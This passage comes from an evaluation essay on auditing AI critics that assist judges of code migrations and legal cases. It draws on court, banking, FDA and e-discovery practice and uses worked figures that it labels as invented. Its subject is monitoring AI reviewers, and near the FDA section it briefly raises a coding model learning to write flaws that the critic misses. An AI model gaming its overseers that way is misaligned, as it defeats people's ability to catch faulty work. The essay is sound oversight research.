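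Much of the gain came from fewer false rejections. One requirement concerns the date of the last payment and whether the plaintiff sued in time. The published rates imply that assisted students caught 31 of 32 defects on this requirement, up from 29, while their false rejections fell from about 42 to 23. The share of the most serious defects caught, those that should block a judgment entirely, rose from 73% to 82%, but there were only 11 such cases, so this is a difference of one.

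The unaided students had the same time, training and checklist as the assisted ones, which makes the comparison fair but the baseline much stronger than the court's current process. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, and their standard procedure has no such checklist. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had a defect that should have prevented it. Assistance might therefore help the court more than it helped the students, but a printed checklist might provide part of that benefit without AI. A trial in the court should also test the checklist alone.

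Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis covers only 204 in each group, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The analysis also seems to treat reviews by the same student as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Students used the assistant for only one session, so they had little time to become complacent. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff start to rely on the assistant too much.

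### What OpenAI has published about its code reviewer

OpenAI's automated code reviewer has been used far more in live work than the court's assistant, but the published evidence on how it affects human reviewers is weaker. Trębacz and colleagues first had people rate its comments on recent changes to open-source projects. The version trained for code review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than a version without that training. After OpenAI deployed the reviewer internally, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

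These figures suggest that engineers find the comments useful. They don't show how many of the faults a human reviewer would have found anyway, how many of the edits were needed, or how many faults the automated reviewer missed. It made no comment on 64% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and nobody reports how many of those were faulty. Authors acted on 46% of the comments on that agent's changes and 53% of those on human-written changes. Either the comments on the agent's code were less accurate, or people were less inclined to act on them.

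Trębacz and colleagues also mention seeing fewer accepted changes that later needed bug fixes. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but they give no numbers or comparison group, and the coding models may have been improving at the same time.

AI developers have compared assisted and unaided reviewers on prepared cases, as in the CriticGPT study and Google DeepMind's experiments with fact-checking raters. Meta's trials were live and randomised, but they measured time. None of these studies shows whether an assistant helps reviewers reach the right verdict more often in their daily work.

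A developer could test at little risk whether the assistant improves verdicts by delaying its comments on a random few per cent of changes. The human reviewer would give a verdict first and then see the comments before the change went live, so the trial would only add some reviewing time. Specialists could then label the changes on which the reviewer switched verdicts. Because reviewers would commit to a verdict before seeing the comments, the result might understate both the help and the harm. The migration team could run the same trial with its critic, as long as no migration runs until the engineer has seen the critic's notes.

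## Deciding whether to deploy and when to check again

Before the team sees any of the specialist's labels, it should decide what result would justify using the critic. Otherwise, people who already like the critic will find it easy to argue after seeing the results that they had always considered a two-point improvement sufficient.

### Writing the rule in advance

The team has to choose a minimum lift, a maximum rise in false acceptances, and what to do if the results are too uncertain to tell whether either threshold is met.

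The minimum lift depends on the cost of running the critic and continuing to check it. Suppose the coding model writes about 1,000 migrations a quarter, and a smaller model now judges them in the engineer's place. At the Opus prices used earlier, a critique adds $0.33 to each verdict. Repeating a 60-label audit every quarter, at $400 a label, adds another $24 per migration. If a false rejection costs about $1,000 in rework, the critic has to prevent the equivalent of 24 false rejections per 1,000 migrations to cover its cost, a lift of 2.4 points. The team sets its minimum at 3 points.

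The limit on false acceptances depends on *r*, the number of false rejections that do as much harm as one false acceptance. A lift of *L* points that comes with a rise of *F* points in false acceptances, measured as a share of all migrations, is then worth

$$L-(r-1)F$$

because the lift has already counted each false acceptance once. With *r* = 4, a 1-point rise cancels out a 3-point lift, so the team sets its limit at 1 point.

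Both thresholds apply to the whole 95% interval, not just to the estimate.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Lift is above 3 points and the change in false acceptances is below +1 point, across both intervals | Deploy |
| Both conditions hold only for some kinds of migration, which the team named in advance | Deploy on those kinds |
| An interval includes its threshold | Label more cases, up to a fixed budget |
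| An interval is entirely on the wrong side of its threshold, or the budget runs out | Do not deploy |

Under this rule, a lift of 2 points with an interval from 1 to 3 is statistically significant but too small to justify deployment. The last row makes the existing process the default when the evidence is inconclusive. A team whose worst mistake is easy to undo might reasonably choose a small staged release instead, if it also makes that choice in advance.

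### One thousand migrations

The judge model gives verdicts on 1,000 unlabelled migrations with and without the critic, and 200 of the verdicts change. The specialist labels 60 of the 200, chosen at random. The assisted judge is right on 42 of them and the unaided judge on 18. (The numbers are invented.)

The assisted verdict was therefore better in 70% of the labelled changes and worse in 30%, a net gain of 40 percentage points. Since 20% of all verdicts changed, the estimated lift is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

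Let *d* be the share of verdicts that changed, *w* the share of labelled changes that the assisted judge won, *n* the number of labels and *N* the number of migrations. The standard error of the lift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4w(1-w)\,d^2}{n}+\frac{(2w-1)^2\,d(1-d)}{N}}$$

which is √(0.00056 + 0.00003), or about 0.024. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 3.3 to 12.7 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, which depends on the number of labels. Running the judge on another 1,000 migrations would barely narrow the interval, but labelling all 200 changes would narrow it to between 5.3 and 10.7 points.

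The lift just passes. To check the other condition, the team sorts the 60 labelled changes by direction.

| | Assisted judge right | Assisted judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed from accept to reject** | 11 faulty migrations stopped | 4 sound migrations turned down |
| **Changed from reject to accept** | 31 sound migrations let through | 14 faulty migrations let through |

The critic prevented 11 false acceptances and caused 14, a net increase of 3. Scaled up from 60 changes to 200, that is 10 per 1,000 migrations, or 1 point. The 8-point lift therefore came entirely from fewer false rejections. The interval for the change in false acceptances runs from −2.3 to +4.3 points, which includes the limit of 1, so the team has to label more cases.

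The specialist labels the other 140 changes for $56,000. The overall estimates stay the same, and the interval for false acceptances, −0.8 to +2.8 points, still includes the limit. But before the audit, the team had named migrations that delete or overwrite data as a separate group, and it can now apply the rule to each group.

| | Delete or overwrite data | Other migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Migrations judged | 100 | 900 |
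| Verdicts changed | 40 | 160 |
| False acceptances prevented / caused | 6 / 24 | 32 / 24 |
| False rejections prevented / caused | 8 / 2 | 94 / 10 |
| Lift, in points | −12.0 (−24.2 to +0.2) | +10.2 (+7.5 to +12.9) |
| Change in false acceptances, in points | +18.0 (+7.9 to +28.1) | −0.9 (−2.5 to +0.7) |

The critic passes the check for ordinary migrations but fails badly for destructive ones, so the team deploys it only on ordinary ones. Widening the intervals to allow for testing two groups doesn't change that decision, although the upper end of the interval for false acceptances on ordinary migrations rises to just under 1 point. Because the team looks at the results twice, the interval at the first look should also be wider, but widening it would have led to the same decision.

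If the team had looked only at the average, it would have seen a significant 8-point improvement and might have used the critic on everything. The judge would then have accepted 24 destructive migrations that it had correctly rejected.

### If lost data costs more

The next table shows the critic's benefit after all 200 labels, for several weights on a false acceptance. The benefit is measured in false rejections avoided per 100 migrations, so the team's minimum is still 3.

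| Cost of one false acceptance, in false rejections | Critic used on all migrations | Critic used on ordinary migrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (5.3 to 10.7) | 10.2 (7.5 to 12.9) |
| 4 | 5.0 (−2.6 to 12.6) | 12.9 (6.1 to 19.7) |
| 10 | −1.0 (−19.3 to 17.3) | 18.2 (1.8 to 34.6) |
| 20 | −11.0 (−47.4 to 25.4) | 27.1 (−5.5 to 59.7) |

If both errors were equally bad, the team could use the critic on everything, though it would do better to leave out the destructive migrations. If one error is more than 9 times as bad as the other, the estimated benefit of using the critic on everything is negative.

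For ordinary migrations, the estimate improves as the cost rises, but the interval widens faster. This is because only 56 of the 160 changed verdicts concern faulty migrations, and at a high cost those 56 determine nearly the whole result. At a cost of 10, the lower end of the interval falls below the minimum of 3, so the team would need more evidence. About 150 more ordinary migrations would probably be enough if the same rates held.

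### After a failed check

The team still has to do something about the destructive migrations. It could go back to the unaided judge, but it has four other options.

| Option | When it looks promising | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge without the critic | The critic mainly corrects mistakes that a better judge wouldn't make | Cases where the two judges differ |
| The critic's verdict alone | The critic is more accurate than the assisted judge | Cases where the critic and the judge differ |
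| Routing by kind of case | The critic helps with some kinds and harms others | A fresh sample, if the team chose the kinds after seeing results |
| A different form of assistance | The judge follows bad advice, or the critic notices real faults but draws the wrong conclusion | Cases where the new form changes the verdict |

A stronger judge is often the simplest option to try. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a stronger Qwen judge without critiques achieved most of the improvement that the critic gave. It did even better with critiques, so a team may want both a stronger judge and a critic.

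Using the critic's verdict alone saves the cost of a judge, and in those experiments it would have reduced accuracy little or not at all. The migration team can't tell from its 200 labels whether this would work, because the critic may also have disagreed with the judge on cases where the judge didn't change its verdict. It also seems a poor choice for destructive migrations if the critic's clean reports misled the judge.

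Routing works only if the team can recognise the kind of migration before anyone judges it. Here, a short program can search each script for commands that delete data and send any migration that contains them to an engineer. If the team had found this group only by searching 20 kinds for the worst result, it would have needed to confirm the pattern on new migrations first.

Changing the form of assistance is worth trying if the judge has been checking the wrong things. Elasky and colleagues report that in at least 89% of false acceptances on the logic puzzles, the judge had adopted the author model's rule and its worked examples, without testing the rule on the grid that mattered. In 35–70% of false acceptances on code, the judge tried only test cases that the author model or the critic had already supplied. Critics made a different mistake. When they objected to correct code, the reason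 was usually that they had traced the program wrongly by hand. (These figures come from the same model-written reviews as the verification rates.)

Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, such as the smallest input that makes a program fail, and asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the critic's account from the author's. They also suggest letting critics agree with the author and letting judges conclude that neither side has supported its claim. They haven't tested these changes. For database migrations, the critic could write its objection as a test that software runs on a copy of the database. The judge would then see whether any records had disappeared, instead of having to trust someone's reading of the script.

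Each option the team tries gives it another chance to pass by luck. The team can compare several options on the old migrations, but it should then test the best one on new migrations, under the same rule.

### Who checks, and how often

US bank supervisors have faced a similar problem with the models that banks use to estimate credit losses and other risks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance on these models, SR 11-7, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced.

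The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still contains much that a team with a critic could use. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before its first use, then monitor whether it still performs as expected. If a bank urgently needs to start earlier, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The migration team is in the same position as a bank that extends a model beyond its original application, which should consider further analysis of the new use.

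The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. In the migration team, the people who built the critic therefore shouldn't decide whether it passed. Somebody else should hold the written rule and have the authority to refuse deployment.

The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the agencies have dropped this requirement, though banks may keep it for their most important models. How often a bank reviews a model now depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with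 more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a critic built on a language model. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers such systems, under the government's new name for AI, "super intelligence". The OCC proposes stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may reassess each use before deployment and after a material change, and may monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The framework creates no new requirements.

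The migration team should still keep a fixed date for its next audit despite the change in the banking guidance, because a critic can become less useful through many small changes, none of them large enough to prompt a new audit. A year between audits is probably too long, since a company may replace its coding model several times in a year. The team's quarterly audit seems more sensible.

The analogy with banks fails in an important way, because the critic affects migrations only through the judge. A bank can compare a model's estimate of losses with the losses that follow. Comparing the critic's verdicts with the truth in the same way would measure the critic's accuracy, but not how much it improves the judge's verdicts. In the invented example, a critic could be right about most destructive migrations and still make the judge's verdicts worse, if the judge mainly followed it when it was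 wrong.

### Planning for changes

A new prompt can be as good a reason to repeat the audit as a new model. For example, the shorter instructions helped the Qwen judge, but with them the software could read only 87% of the gpt-oss judge's verdicts after a debate, down from over 99%.

If every edit to a prompt required $24,000 of labels, the team would soon stop either editing or auditing. The FDA has dealt with the same problem in medical software that manufacturers want to keep improving. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of guidance first finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan contains the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues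 guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Some other changes still require one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The migration team could write a similar plan on one page. For a change in the critic's wording, the team might rerun the judge on the stored migrations, label any verdicts that newly differ, and apply the original thresholds. For a new coding model, the team would need new migrations and new labels. The plan would not cover letting the critic reject migrations by itself, because the company would no longer be using an assisted judge. The team would need a new rule for that.

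A company that approves its own plan lacks the outside reviewer that makes the FDA's system credible. It also may not control every change, since a supplier can update a model without changing its name. A more basic difference is that patients' bodies don't adapt to the software that reads their scans, but a coding model that trains on the judge's verdicts may learn to write code whose flaws the new critic misses. Testing the new critic on stored migrations can't prepare a team for that.

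### Signs of change between audits

Some warnings need no labels. The team can keep running the judge with and without the critic on 300 randomly chosen migrations a month, which costs about $360. In the audit, 20% of verdicts changed. The standard error of the difference between a monthly figure and the audit's is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{300}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{1000}}=0.026$$

so a limit of three standard errors means investigating if the monthly figure falls below about 12% or rises above 28%. If nothing has changed, chance alone would cause an alarm in roughly one check out of 370.

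The team can set limits in the same way for the share of migrations that the judge accepts and the share of verdicts that its software can't read. It should track ordinary and destructive migrations separately, because a fall in one group could hide a rise in the other. Monitoring several figures will produce more false alarms.

An alarm is a reason to label some recent cases, but it doesn't prove that the critic has stopped working. Even so, if the acceptance rate for destructive migrations jumps, the team should probably send those migrations to an engineer while the specialist investigates. If people are the judges, the team would have to withhold the critic's notes on a random share of migrations, as in a live trial, to measure the notes' effect.

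### Sampling what the judge accepted

None of these figures would reveal a fault that the judge accepts both with and without the critic. To find such faults, the specialist has to keep labelling a random sample of accepted migrations.

Lawyers do something very similar when they search for evidence. A party to a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document, but reading a whole company's email would take too long. Software or search terms pick out the documents likely to be relevant, and nobody reads the rest. According to Grossman and Cormack, lawyers presume that this remainder, the *null set*, is irrelevant. An *elusion test* checks that presumption by having someone read a random sample of it. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a January 2023 court order, described in a document on FindLaw, required one side to redo part of its search and then run an elusion test.

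The accepted migrations are the team's null set. Suppose the judge rejects 150 migrations in a quarter, 100 of which are faulty, and accepts 850. The specialist labels 60 of the accepted ones and finds three faulty, an *elusion rate* of 5%. Even this low rate implies about 42 missed faults among the 850, so the judge caught about 70% of all faults (100 of 142). With only 60 labels, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 92%.

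ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of specialists in legal document review, recommends working backwards from the share of relevant documents that the search must find. If the team wants the judge to catch at least 80% of faults, and the judge has caught 100, it can miss no more than 25, or 2.9% of the accepted migrations. By the rule of three, the specialist would have to label about 100 accepted migrations and find no faults.

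An elusion test is also incomplete by itself. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate how much of the relevant material a search found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. If only 60 of the 150 rejected migrations were faulty, the judge would have caught 59% of faults instead of 70%, even though the elusion rate would be the same. So the specialist should also label some of the rejected migrations.

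Courts have no single standard for these checks. Grossman, in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, notes that as of January 2021 no recognised body certified the tools or the methods of validating them. The parties therefore argue about how to validate the tools, preferably before the search. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes a frequently cited 2018 order that set out the whole procedure, including validation.

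The law firm Sidley reports that in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs wanted samples with 98% confidence and a margin of error of 2 points, while OpenAI proposed 95% and 5 points. Under the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms require about 3,380 documents and OpenAI's require 385. At $400 a label, samples of those sizes would cost the migration team $1.35 million and $154,000. Legal teams can consider samples this large because a reviewer can usually judge an email by reading it, without restoring a database.

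Elusion tests also don't include an unaided judge for comparison, so they can show that too many faults are getting through but not whether the critic is responsible. They count every miss equally, although one deleted customer table may matter more than a hundred slow queries. The team should therefore sample destructive migrations more heavily and weight the results.

Timing is a bigger problem, because an accepted migration may already have destroyed data by the time a specialist checks it, whereas a lawyer who finds a relevant email in the null set can still hand it over. The team can avoid this in the cases it samples by choosing them as soon as the judge accepts them and holding each migration back until the specialist has finished.
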